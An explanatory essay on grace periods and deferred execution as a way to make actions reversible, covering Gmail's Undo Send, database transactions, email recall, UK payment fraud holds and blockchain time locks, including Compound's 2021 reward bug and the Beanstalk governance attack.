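# Grace periods and deferred execution as a way to make actions reversible

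## What a delay does to an action

In computing, a grace period is a delay between an order and its final effect, during which someone can still cancel the order. The delay makes an action reversible for a while when nothing could reverse it afterwards. Email programs, payment networks, file stores and services that keep encryption keys all use grace periods, which last from a few seconds to several weeks. The idea is much older than AI agents, but it has recently become important to people who build them. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as mail services and command shells.

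In March 2009 Google added an experimental feature called Undo Send to Gmail. When the user clicked "Send", Gmail held the message for five seconds and showed an "Undo" link next to the confirmation (Leggett, 2009, *New in Labs*). Clicking the link in that time brought the message back to the compose screen. Otherwise Gmail sent the message, and the feature could no longer undo it.

The message goes through the same stages as every later case. First, someone orders the action. The action is then pending, which means it has not yet taken final effect and someone can still cancel it. The pending state ends either in cancellation, after which the recipient never learns that there was a message, or in finalisation, when the action takes final effect and can no longer be cancelled. The window is the time between the order and finalisation.

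Describing any such delay requires specifying what the system holds back, for how long, whom it notifies, who can cancel, and what finalises the action. Gmail holds back the whole message for five seconds, which users can now extend to as many as 30, according to Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. It notifies only the sender, through the link, and in practice only someone at the sender's screen can cancel. A timer finalises the message without further consent. Leggett noted that the message still goes if the user closes Gmail or the browser crashes in those few seconds. These particulars depend on one another. Five seconds may be plenty, for example, but only if someone is still looking at the screen.

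A delay comes after the user gives the order, whereas a confirmation prompt comes before it. Gmail's earlier Mail Goggles, for example, made people solve five simple sums in under a minute before they could send an email, according to the news report *Regret that email?* (2009). Leggett argued for the delay because people often notice a mistake immediately after they click. He said his theory was that five seconds would catch most regrettable messages, but he gave no figures for it.

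### Gray's three classes of action

Database engineers had worked out the underlying rule long before, for cash machines. Their basic unit is the transaction, a group of steps that a computer treats as one. A transfer between two bank accounts takes money out of the first and puts it into the second, and the bank cannot allow only the first step to happen. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) traces the idea to contract law and illustrates it with a wedding. The couple may negotiate for years, and either of them can still refuse when the minister asks if they will marry. The agreement binds them once both have said "I do" and the minister has pronounced them married.

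In a computer, the counterpart of that pronouncement is the commit, the moment when all of a transaction's effects become permanent together. If something goes wrong before then, the transaction aborts and none of its effects survive. Lindsay explains in the 2008 retrospective *Jim Gray at IBM* that the system commits a transaction by appending one record to a log on permanent storage. Because the change of state is a single write, a transaction is never partly binding.

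Gray then sorted the actions inside a transaction by what an abort has to do about them:

- An unprotected action needs no attention. If a program has written to a temporary file, nobody has to clean up after it.
- A protected action is one that the system can undo and must undo if the transaction aborts. Changes to database records belong here, and the system can reverse them because it has logged the old value along with the new.
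- A real action is one that nobody can undo once it has happened. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

His rule for the last class, real actions, was that they "must be deferred until transaction commit". When a transaction calls for a machine to pay out cash, the system at first only adds the instruction to a list. If the transaction aborts, the system discards the list and the machine pays out nothing. If the transaction commits, the system carries out each instruction on the list. The instructions are numbered so that a system that crashes partway through and starts the list again can recognise and discard duplicates.

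In Gray's method, a delayed payout is only an entry in a list, which a computer can erase. A real action can therefore be undone like a protected one until the delay ends. Undo Send delays a message in the same way, and some recent software for running AI agents applies Gray's rule to whatever an agent tries to send out.

Messages are harder to classify than cash. Gray put conventional message operations among the protected actions, along with database changes. Lindsay, restating the same three classes, counted messages that go outside the database system as real. The two placements are compatible if a message's class depends on where it is at the time. A message is protected while it is inside a system that can withdraw it, and becomes real when it leaves that system. An email is still protected during Gmail's five-second delay.

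Gray's deferral ends when the transaction has run to completion and left the records in a consistent state, whereas Gmail's ends after five seconds, whether or not anyone has checked anything. A commit lets through any mistake that only a person would recognize as one. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes such transactions as "committed erroneously". They were valid by the system's rules, and the reasons for regretting them came to light later, from outside the system. The email that finally moved Leggett to build his feature had gone to the wrong Larry. The address was presumably valid, so no consistency rule would have stopped it. A grace period gives a person time to reconsider an action like this, provided that someone is there to do so.

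One party may also stop being able to cancel before another does. Gray describes a two-phase procedure for transactions shared by several computers, in which a coordinator first asks every participant whether it is ready. A participant can back out until it answers yes. After that it can no longer abort alone, although the transaction has not yet committed and a refusal from another participant would still stop it.

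### Deferral, compensation and restoring

People use "undo" for at least three different operations. One is deferral, described above, in which the system holds back an effect so that cancelling prevents it. For example, aborting a transaction leaves the cash in the machine.

Compensation is a second action that offsets an effect that has already happened. In Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid a worker lets the first payment stand and runs another transaction to pay the difference. This corrects the accounts, but the worker was short of money in the meantime. Compensation can fall far short, as in Lindsay's example of a fired missile, where it might consist of reducing the recorded stock by one and sending apologies.

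Restoring from a copy means rebuilding an earlier or lost state from stored material. If a disk failure destroys the current records, a database system can take an old copy and replay the logged changes on top of it. This can be exact, which compensation seldom is, but it can restore only what was stored. Gray illustrated this limit with Theseus, who unrolled a string as he went into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was his log, and it let him undo his entry but not the killing of the Minotaur.

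Deferral gives the cleanest result of the three, but it isn't always possible, as Gray's example of a travel agent shows. To arrange a customer's trip, the agent has to deal with airlines, hotels and car rental firms. The customer sees the trip as one transaction, but the airline treats its own booking as a complete transaction that commits immediately, so the agent cannot abort it afterwards. If the customer calls off the trip, the agent has to run a compensating transaction with each firm, such as cancelling the reservation. The agent could not defer the bookings because it needed the firms' answers to continue planning. Gray proposed that each booking return, along with its result, the name of the transaction that would compensate for it, so that the agent's system always had a current list of what it would have to reverse. Where no program could reverse a booking, he suggested that the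 compensating transaction might just send a person a message asking for help.

### Two kinds of delay

A delay can postpone all of an action's effects or only the part that nobody could reverse. When an email program waits five seconds before sending a message, the message affects nobody but its sender during that time. When a user moves a file to the trash, it disappears from its folder immediately, including for everyone who shares the folder, but the system keeps the contents for some time before erasing them permanently. Engineers call this soft delete, and they call the final erasure a purge.

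The difference matters first for who is likely to notice a mistake. While Gmail holds a message, the recipient cannot object to it, so the mistake is caught only if the sender has second thoughts. A soft-deleted file disappears from view immediately, so the people who use it can notice the mistake too. A colleague who needs the file the next morning will ask where it went, and has a good chance of asking before it is purged.

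The drawback of a soft delete is that the harm starts immediately. A program that reads the file every hour fails at the next hour, and recovering the file on Thursday does not repair what went wrong on Wednesday. Cancelling the delete restores the contents completely, but any harm their absence caused has to be compensated for, like that of any other past event. This approach also works only for actions with a visible effect that the system can take back. Sending an email doesn't qualify, because the sender would want to undo somebody having read it.

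The two kinds of delay also differ in how long they can last. When a system holds back the whole effect, everyone waiting for it has to keep waiting. In a database, if a second transaction reads the unfinished results of a first one and commits, the first can no longer abort cleanly, so the system must hide those results until the first has committed. Gray found this workable for transactions that last a second or two. He saw no good way to keep everything hidden for transactions that last days or weeks, and he proposed letting other transactions see the uncommitted changes and accepting weaker consistency in return. Soft delete makes a similar trade, since everyone sees the deletion and carries on as though it were final. This is a large part of why a trash folder can keep items for weeks, while an outgoing email can be held for only seconds.

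### What silence means

Sooner or later, nobody will respond to an action before its window closes. With a grace period, the action then goes ahead because nobody cancelled it, whereas with an approval step it lapses because nobody agreed to it.

CodePipeline, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that moves new software through stages towards release, has a manual approval step that stops a release until a person with the right permission approves or rejects it. According to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*, if no one responds within seven days, the step fails and the release goes no further. The software platform GitHub offers both timed delays and approval steps. Its *Deployments and environments* describes a wait timer, which delays a job by one minute to 30 days, and a list of up to six required reviewers, one of whom must approve the job before it can run. A job with only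 a wait timer can run when the timer ends, but according to an older edition of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a job that needs approval fails automatically if nobody approves it within 30 days.

Notice matters more for a grace period than for an approval step, because an action in a grace period goes ahead if nobody responds, while one awaiting approval does not. AWS lets a team set up an approval step that notifies nobody. If the approvers never hear of it, the release doesn't go out, and someone will probably notice and complain. If the notice of a grace period fails to arrive, the action goes through just as if everyone had reviewed and accepted it. However, an approval step requires work every time, including the many times when nothing is wrong, and letting an unanswered request lapse is safe only where doing nothing is safe.

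Research on automation has long treated approval and veto as neighbouring designs. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts by itself. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a version of level 6 in a simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones. The computer armed and fired the weapons automatically, but the operator could veto each step in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. During the simulation, chat messages took some targets off the list, and the operator was supposed to stop those strikes.

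Operators with the veto answered questions about the current situation better than the others, but they destroyed more wrong targets than operators with intermediate levels of help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this to complacency. The evidence for this is weak, because the study had only 12 participants, three per design, and the difference in wrong strikes was not statistically significant. Operators who had to fire every weapon by hand also destroyed more wrong targets than the intermediate groups, and complacency about a computer that fires by itself cannot explain their errors.

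Direct comparisons of the two defaults are also inconclusive. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reviews two drone studies by Ruff and colleagues. In the first, operators did better when the computer needed their consent than when they had only a veto. The second found no significant difference between the two, though shorter time limits for the veto raised the operators' workload and worsened their performance. Operators in the second study also regularly carried out the computer's announced action by hand before the time ran out, which the designers had not planned for. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that the operators either did not trust the recommendation or were not properly evaluating it.

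## Undo send in email

Gmail's Undo Send and similar features hold an outgoing message in a queue while a timer runs. If the sender doesn't cancel before the timer ends, the service sends the message.

Mail software that follows *The JSON Meta Application Protocol (JMAP) for Mail* (Jenkins and Newman, 2019), a standard for exchanging data between mail programs and servers, labels each outgoing message pending, final or canceled. According to Docs.rs' *melib 0.8.13*, the documentation for one such piece of software, a message is final once the server has relayed it to at least one recipient and can no longer recall it. An email to twenty people at different companies is therefore final when the first copy leaves, even if the other nineteen are still on the sender's server.

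The sender's server cannot pull a message back after handing it over because the message is no longer its responsibility. Mail servers pass messages to one another under a set of rules called SMTP. Under the procedure in Klensin's *SMTP* (2008), the sending server opens a connection, gives the addresses of the sender and the recipients, and transmits the text. When the receiving server replies that it has accepted the message, "a formal handoff of responsibility" takes place. The receiving server must then either deliver the message or report that it could not, and it may pass the message to other servers under the same terms. SMTP has no command for recalling a message. Klensin's draft revision, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2025), keeps the same rule.

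The rule keeps mail from getting lost, since some server is always responsible for each message. It also means that sending becomes final when the other server accepts the message, so a mail service can offer an undo only before then.

### Gmail's five seconds

Before he built Undo Send, Leggett would rush to close his browser or unplug his internet connection when he made a mistake, but Gmail had almost always sent the email already. The feature spent six years in Gmail Labs, a collection of experiments that users had to switch on themselves. In June 2015, Google made it a regular setting of Gmail on the web (Google, *Undo Send for Gmail on the web*, 2015). It was off by default, except for people already using the Labs version. Users could choose a cancellation window of five to 30 seconds (Kokalitcheva, *Gmail now officially lets you ‘Undo Send’ those really embarrassing e-mails*, 2015).

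Gmail's default delay is now five seconds, and Google's help page *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds as the choices. It lists no way to turn the delay off, so Gmail apparently holds every message for at least five seconds. This matters because people who have never sent an email to the wrong person are unlikely to look for a setting that prevents it.

Gmail displays "Message sent" during the delay, before it has sent the email. *An email to the wrong Larry* (2026), a post on the design blog Unsung, praises this as "shifting time from the past to the near future". Undo appears to reverse a send that has already happened, but Gmail has only postponed it.

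Gmail still sends the message if the browser closes or crashes, which is important because the sender has already read that it was sent. A crashed browser cannot send anything, so Google's servers must already have the message. If Gmail left the message in the drafts folder instead, every crash during the window would produce an unsent email that the sender had no reason to check. Senders want most of their messages to go out, and a missing job application can do more damage than one with a spelling mistake.

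The drawback is that a sender who loses the connection can no longer cancel. Leggett's old trick of unplugging the internet now has the reverse effect, because it cuts off the "Undo" link and leaves the timer running. Switching to another part of a mail program could also make undoing impossible, as Haugen and Crichton (2015) remarked in *Dynamic Delay In Undo Functionality Based On Email Message Characteristics*, a patent application for Google. The sender may therefore have less time to cancel than the full delay.

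### Where the message waits

A mail program can also hold the message on the sender's own device, usually in a folder called the outbox. The sender can then cancel without an internet connection, and unplugging again stops the message. However, a message stored only on a laptop can't be sent while the laptop is off. A fault during a hold on the server may send an email the sender wanted to stop, while a fault during a hold on the device is more likely to delay an email the sender wanted to send.

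Some programs can hold mail for much longer. In the classic version of Microsoft's Outlook for Windows, a user can write a rule that delays outgoing mail by up to 120 minutes. The message stays in the outbox until then, and the sender can open and correct it there without having to click an undo link before it disappears. A delay of several minutes also gives people time to notice mistakes after they have turned to something else. It is a nuisance in a quick exchange, though, because every reply arrives late. Recipients rarely notice Gmail's 30 seconds, but they will notice a half-hour delay if they are on the phone with the sender, waiting for the message.

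Haugen and Crichton also mention the possibility of delivering the message to the recipient's mailbox but keeping it invisible until the delay is over, which would work only if the recipient's mail system supported it. *Enhancing Email Functionality using Late Bound Content* (2019) describes a way to get a similar effect with ordinary email. The message arrives at once, but part of its content is an image that stays on a server under the sender's control. The sender can keep editing that content until the recipient opens the email, when the server cancels the sender's editing key.

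This design defers only the email's content, and the window for undoing the send closes when the recipient reads the message, which nobody can undo. A fixed timer can only approximate that moment. The window may last hours if the recipient is asleep, or almost no time if the recipient is looking at the inbox, and the sender cannot know in advance which it will be. The recipient can also see from the start that an email has arrived.

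### Recalling a delivered message

Microsoft has long offered Message Recall, which tries to remove an email after it has arrived rather than delay sending it. The original version depended on the Outlook program on the recipient's computer. In 2019, the IT news site Petri reported that recall worked only if the recipient used Outlook, belonged to the same organisation as the sender, and had not read the message or moved it out of the inbox. Petri also noted that when Microsoft designed the feature, mail was slower and few people were constantly connected to their mailboxes, so a sender could expect some time before anyone read a message. Most of that time disappeared once people could read email on their phones.

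In 2019 Microsoft reported that people still made about 800,000 recall attempts a day on Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023). The success rate was 40%, so roughly 480,000 attempts failed each day.

Microsoft released a new version in 2023 that runs on its own servers. When a sender recalls a message, the server finds it in each recipient's mailbox and permanently deletes it, regardless of which folder it is in or which mail program the recipient uses. It can also delete messages the recipient has read, unless an administrator forbids this. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports a success rate above 90% for the new version, compared with 40% for the old one.

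Those two percentages are not directly comparable. Microsoft told a reader that the old version's figure came from tens of millions of recalls on Exchange Online. The new version's figure came from several months of use by Microsoft's own employees, who averaged 97% over two of those months. Those employees presumably write mostly to colleagues on the same system, where recall works best. Office 365 for IT Pros warned that organisations with a lot of external mail would see lower rates.

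The meaning of "success" also changed between the versions. The old version could delete only messages still marked as unread, so each success removed an email that the recipient had probably not seen. The new version counts a deletion as a success even if the recipient has already read the email. The success rate could therefore rise a great deal without reducing the number of people who read something they were not supposed to. Microsoft has not published that number, which is what matters to a sender who has attached the wrong salary list.

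Message Recall is therefore a form of compensation, since the email has already arrived. If nobody has opened the message, the outcome is nearly as good as if Gmail had held it back. If somebody has, that reader may still remember it after the deletion, and other copies remain. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* states that the system cannot recall copies that a recipient has forwarded manually. Mailboxes under a legal hold also keep a copy for investigators.

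Compensation can have side effects, and here they affected the recipients. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) acknowledged that some people were confused when messages they had read vanished. Microsoft then let administrators turn on a notice to recipients, although such a notice may draw attention to the email that the sender hoped they would forget. After customers asked for a limit, Microsoft also set a maximum age for recallable messages, 365 days by default. Before that, a sender could delete a message of any age from a colleague's mailbox.

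Once a message is in someone else's system, the sender needs permission from whoever runs that system to remove it. Until this year, Message Recall worked only within the sender's organisation, even when the recipient's organisation also used Exchange Online. Microsoft had the technical ability to recall messages across organisations but cited legal and privacy reasons for not doing so. In July 2026 it announced that organisations could start accepting recalls from one another, with the rollout to begin in August. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) explains that the feature is off by default and that the receiving organisation must list each outside organisation whose recalls it will accept; all other outside recalls fail. Messages sent to other services, such as Gmail and Proton, still can't be recalled, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant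 Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026).

During a grace period, by contrast, the sender can cancel the message without anyone's permission. The recipient's email system, whether Gmail, Exchange or a self-hosted server, does not matter because the message has not reached it yet.

Chat apps avoid the problem of consent between organisations because one company usually runs the service for both sides. *Enhancing Email Functionality using Late Bound Content* noted in 2019 that Slack let senders retract and edit messages and that WeChat allowed retraction for two minutes. Both act on messages that have already been sent, so this is compensation again, even when it happens quickly. The recipient can read a WeChat message during those two minutes, unlike an email held during Gmail's 30-second delay.

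### A delay that depends on the message

A fixed delay holds a note to a friend for as long as an announcement to the whole company. Haugen and Crichton proposed varying the delay in a patent application that Google filed in 2012. Their system gives each email an "impact score" and holds the email for a time proportional to the score.

The score would rise with the number of recipients, including everyone on a mailing list, and with their importance, which the system could read off an organisational chart. Angry language or an unusual number of typing errors would also raise it. Other warning signs could include writing on a phone, or at midnight on a Saturday, when the inventors suspected drunkenness, the same concern behind Mail Goggles. Signs of urgency could shorten the delay. Some signals are ambiguous, and the inventors admit that a user sending many emails quickly may be making mistakes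 or may just be in a hurry. The user could always override the delay and send immediately.

The system would then shorten the delay for a kind of message if users often chose to send such messages before the delay ended, and lengthen it if they often tried to undo them afterward. It would keep adjusting until both were rare. To do this, it would need to record undo requests that came too late to work.

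The application is less clear about what the score measures. It defines impact as the likelihood that the user will want to undo the message, but the number of recipients seems to bear more on how much harm a mistake would do. A system that learned only from how often people clicked "Undo" might give a longer delay to a harmless typing error in a note to a friend than to the rarer but more serious mistake of sending a confidential file to a whole mailing list. The application reports no trial and suggests no specific delays, and Gmail's published settings still offer only the four fixed choices.

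### How soon people notice

Leggett's theory was that five seconds would catch most regrettable emails. Anyone with Gmail's records could test this by measuring how soon people click "Undo" and counting how many later wish they had. Google's announcements from 2009, 2015 and 2023 contain no such figures, and there appears to be no public test of the theory. Internet News' *Gmail Users Get an 'Undo Send' Option* reported at the time that testing had shown five seconds to be enough, but Leggett's post, which it cites, offers only his theory and the remark that the feature had saved him several times.

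The recall figures give a rough idea of how many people notice a mistake too late for a short delay to help. Petri put the number of active Office 365 users at 200 million in 2019, so 800,000 attempts a day is about one for every 250 users. This probably undercounts regret, since many people knew that recall seldom worked and did not try it. It is also a poor guide to how often five seconds is too short, because Microsoft did not report how soon after sending people tried to recall a message, and some of them may have had no undo window.

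*Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter* (2022) reviews a survey by Knapp and colleagues, in which 155 people described things they wished they had not said. Blunders, direct attacks or criticism, remarks about groups and revealing too much made up 73.8% of the causes. Two surveys of students by Meyer, with 204 and 173 participants, found that a bad emotional state was often a cause. All three surveys covered spoken remarks and did not measure how long the regret took, so they don't show how soon people regret an email.

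One short delay probably doesn't suit every kind of mistake. Somebody who has forgotten an attachment may notice at once, but somebody furious with a colleague will probably still be furious 30 seconds later. Leggett himself sometimes regretted a message only "the morning after", when no version of Undo Send could have helped.

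## Holds on payments and time locks on blockchains

Like an email, a payment is out of the sender's control once the recipient has it. The recipient can withdraw the money or move it to another account, and the payer then needs somebody else's cooperation to get it back. Banks therefore hold some payments before passing them on, and the developers of some blockchain systems delay changes to the programs that control people's money. These delays last for days and are meant partly to stop theft, whereas Gmail's five-second delay is only for honest mistakes.

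### Bank holds on suspected fraud

In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money, for example by posing as the victim's bank. The victim places the order themselves, so checking the payer's identity does not reveal the fraud. The victim will probably still believe the fraudster 30 seconds later, so an undo button would not help much either, and someone who isn't deceived has to step in.

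British banks must normally credit the payee's account by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* on the new rules. Since 30 October 2024, regulations have let the payer's bank hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank can do this only if it establishes, by the end of the next business day, reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If the order arrives on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and can then hold the payment until the end of Friday. The rules cover only sterling payments within the UK, and exclude those that the payee initiates, such as many card payments.

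"Reasonable grounds" means more than speculation but less than knowledge. An unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, since even people with regular habits sometimes make one. The regulator dropped a list of risk factors and types of fraud from its draft after firms objected that fraudsters change their methods and that banks might feel pushed to delay any payment that matched an item. The scheme resembles Haugen and Crichton's proposal to vary the delay on an email according to its content, except that most payments are not held at all.

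During the hold, the money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but the payer cannot spend it. By the end of the next business day, the bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs from them. It should not tell the payer if it suspects that they are part of the fraud. The bank may use the time only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the payee's bank, and decide whether to pay. Once it establishes that it should pay, it must do so immediately, so four days is a maximum rather than a fixed delay like Gmail's.

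The bank makes the final decision, but a hold does not change the terms on which it can refuse a payment. The Financial Conduct Authority said this when firms asked what to do if the four days ended and they had no evidence beyond their original suspicion. The delay gives the bank time to find grounds for refusal, and if it finds none, the payment presumably has to go through.

Refusing a payment may also achieve little, because a payer who still trusts the fraudster can order the same payment through another bank. The bank therefore has to change the payer's mind, which is usually unnecessary with a cancelled email because the sender has already had second thoughts. Firms wanted confirmation that they could use the hold to talk the payer out of the payment, and the regulator agreed that the rules do not prevent this.

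The payee's bank sometimes has another chance to stop the money. It must normally make incoming money available at once, but it is not liable for a delay if releasing the money would break the laws on money laundering or terrorist financing. It is also not liable if, for reasons outside the bank's control, its responsible officer cannot yet tell whether releasing the money would break those laws. During the delay, the money has left the payer's bank but the recipient can't spend it.

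### The cost of holding honest payments

Several firms objected that banks would delay legitimate payments. They were particularly worried about payment initiation services, which start payments from a customer's bank account on the customer's behalf. Such a service cannot cancel a payment once the bank has delayed it, and may wait four days to find out whether it succeeded. A shop that receives no money may assume the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the payment days later. The Financial Conduct Authority replied that it had no power to change the rules on cancellation. It also declined to make banks notify these services of a delay, though it said it was considering the point in its wider policy.

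A bank that delays a payment owes the customer any interest and charges that result directly, such as a late fee on a credit card bill, even if it then refuses the payment. It owes nothing for wider losses, such as an investment the customer could not make in time. A separate rule, in force since 7 October 2024, requires payment firms to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud. A bank that expects to pay for a fraud has a good reason to hold a doubtful payment, and it bears only part of the cost if the payment turns out to be legitimate. Banks could therefore hold too many payments.

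Deciding whether they do would require figures on how many held payments were fraudulent and how many were honest. The regulator published its guidance less than a month after the rules took effect, so it had no results to report. It planned to collect data through its ordinary supervision of firms at first and to consult on a permanent system later. It expects banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, how much money was involved and whether the payment eventually went through. These records may be hard to interpret, because a payment that went through after a hold may have been honest, or the payer may have insisted on sending money to a fraudster.

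### How a time lock works

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, usually with no bank or other central operator that can reverse an entry. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, run programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A time lock is a smart contract that makes an instruction wait in a queue before it can take effect.

Compound, an Ethereum service for lending and borrowing digital currencies, has a time lock contract called Timelock. Holders of Compound's token, COMP, vote on changes to its programs. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security company that audited Timelock when it was new, wrote that the contract can carry out an order only after it has been queued for at least two days.

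According to Compound's documentation, a proposed change waits two days for review, and voting then lasts three days. If a majority and at least 400,000 votes support the proposal, anyone can add it to the queue in the Timelock contract. Anyone can then execute it after a further delay of at least two days, which Timelock's code limits to 30 days. The whole process therefore takes at least a week.

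When an order enters the queue, Timelock stores a digital fingerprint of the contract it calls, the data and money it sends, and its earliest execution time. *Compound V2 Proposal Execution and Timelock*, by cursedid0l, explains that Timelock recalculates the fingerprint at execution and checks that it is in the queue. This prevents anyone from queuing a harmless order, waiting two days and then substituting a different one.

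The code also sets a 14-day "grace period", but the term has a different meaning in Timelock. This grace period starts when the mandatory delay ends, and it is the time in which someone may execute the order. If a proposal enters the queue at noon on 1 June with a two-day delay, nobody can execute it before noon on 3 June. Anyone can execute it from then until noon on 17 June, after which it expires.

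The order does not become final after two days, because someone still has to trigger its execution. Cancelling works at any time before execution, so the window for it lasts at least two days and can last up to 16. If nobody executes the order, it lapses, as it would in an approval step. This is a weak safeguard, because one interested person is enough to execute the order. The expiry is more useful for preventing someone from executing an old proposal months later, when circumstances have changed and people have forgotten about it.

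The delay also helps people who cannot cancel a change. Compound describes its system as "time-delayed, opt-out", meaning that users who dislike a coming change can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

### Compound's faulty update of 2021

In April 2021, a proposal to add a two-day review period before each Compound vote appeared on the voting site Tally (2021). The period was meant to give the community more time to check new code for errors. Until then, voting began almost immediately. Compound's present rules include the two-day period.

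They did not prevent a serious error that autumn. Proposal 62 changed how Compound divides its COMP rewards between lenders and borrowers, and fixed an older bug. Its author submitted it on 21 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token*. Compound's newsletter records that it passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September. The new code contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Within hours they had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*.

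Compound's token holders choose a group of people, the Pause Guardian, who can disable certain functions without waiting for a vote if someone discovers a vulnerability. However, Compound's documentation lists only four such functions: creating deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations. Claiming rewards isn't one of them, so any repair had to go through the normal procedure of review, vote and time lock, which Blockworks reported would take at least seven days. Compound Labs, the company that developed the system, had introduced this procedure partly to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through.

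The first proposed repair would have suspended all COMP rewards. Its author cancelled it after the vote because it would have broken other companies' software that relied on claiming COMP. The slow procedure had thus given someone time to catch a mistake in the repair. The next attempt, Proposal 64, passed by 1,037,107 votes to none. On 7 October Compound Labs announced that it could be executed in two days, as quoted by ForkLog (2021). Up to $43 million was still at risk during those two days, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed but Two Day Wait Remains*. Users could therefore exploit the bug for about ten days, even though the vote for the repair was unanimous.

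The loss also grew while the repair was pending. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, had initially pointed out that the faulty contract held a limited amount of COMP, which capped what users could take. But before the repair could take effect, someone triggered a function that moved another $68.8 million worth of COMP from a reserve into the contract, according to Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug*. Voting and queueing are public, so anyone who wanted to exploit the bug could see roughly how much time was left.

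ForkLog put the total loss at $82 million, while Tom's Hardware put it at roughly $162 million. Much of the gap probably comes from whether the count includes the later transfer, since $80 million and $68.8 million add up to about $149 million. The price of COMP also changed from day to day, and some reports counted tokens that were at risk but not yet claimed.

The bug introduced by Proposal 62 began doing damage only after that proposal's delay ended, and the damage continued while the repair waited out a delay of the same length. A system can reduce this problem by requiring a long wait for changes but letting someone stop a function quickly. Compound's Pause Guardian works this way, and it cannot switch a function back on or stop users from withdrawing their money, which limits the harm from misuse. The guardian did not help in 2021 because nobody had foreseen the need to stop rewards.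 Stopping them quickly would also have caused problems for other companies' software, as the cancelled proposal would have.

### The attack on Beanstalk

Beanstalk, another Ethereum service, issued a digital currency called the Bean that was meant to stay at one US dollar. People who deposited Beans and certain other assets received voting power. Under an emergency procedure, once a proposal had been public for 24 hours, a two-thirds majority could pass it and put it into effect immediately.

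On 16 April 2022 someone submitted proposals 18 and 19 to Beanstalk. At a public meeting the next day, Beanstalk's creators said they had noticed the proposals because they were the first that the development team had not known about in advance. Both seemed to be requests to donate 250,000 Beans to Ukraine. The code of one was public and did make such a donation, and the creators took the other for a duplicate. They found this strange, but said "we didn't think much of it".

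A little over 24 hours later, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan is borrowed and repaid within one blockchain transaction. Like the database transactions that Gray described, a blockchain transaction takes effect either as a whole or not at all, so the lender can safely lend a huge sum to a stranger without collateral. The attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk, which gave them more than two-thirds of the votes, and passed the malicious proposal. The proposal transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, who repaid the loan and kept the rest. These steps all happened in a single transaction, so nobody had time to react once it began.

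*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, puts the attack at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April and the theft at about $77 million, excluding Beans. Other accounts give about $180 million. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, this larger figure was a paper loss that included Beans, which lost 90% of their value immediately after the attack. The attacker's net profit was about $75 million.

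Halborn's *Explained* says that the one-day delay should have given people a chance to prevent the attack, but that the proposal "apparently went unnoticed". But Beanstalk's creators said they had seen both proposals and thought them odd. After the theft, they used their ownership rights over the contract to pause Beanstalk and remove its voting system. Doing this a day earlier would presumably have stopped the attack, but they had not checked what the proposal would do.

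Checking the malicious proposal would have been difficult. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), it referred to a contract at an address that the attacker had calculated in advance, and the attacker put the contract there only during the final transaction. Reviewers therefore had no code to read at that address during the 24 hours, and a delay is much less useful when the proposer can supply the code later. A careful reviewer could still have noticed that the address was empty and might have blocked the proposal for that reason.

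Beanstalk's 24-hour wait also came too early, before the deciding votes, and the proposal took effect as soon as they were cast. During the wait nobody could see that it was going to pass, because the attacker had not yet borrowed the money to vote with. Compound's time lock starts after the vote, so everyone knows which changes have passed and has two days to respond. Compound also records each person's voting power before voting opens, so tokens borrowed later do not count. Beanstalk's creators concluded that the voting system needed protection against flash loans, but a delay between the vote and its effect would also have given them a chance to respond.

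Beanstalk's later rules, published by Goverland, require a group of people to carry out the result of each vote, so a proposal has no effect until the group agrees to execute it. An urgent proposal can still pass after 24 hours with a two-thirds majority, but the group does not have to follow a vote distorted by a flash loan or similar attack.

### Seeing a proposal without being able to cancel it

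In July 2024, someone proposed that Compound move 499,000 COMP into an outside contract called goldCOMP. Members flagged the proposal as malicious on Compound's discussion forum, but it passed. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) explains that nobody had the authority to veto it. According to Compound's documentation, only a proposal's author can cancel it, unless the author's voting power falls below the level needed to make proposals.

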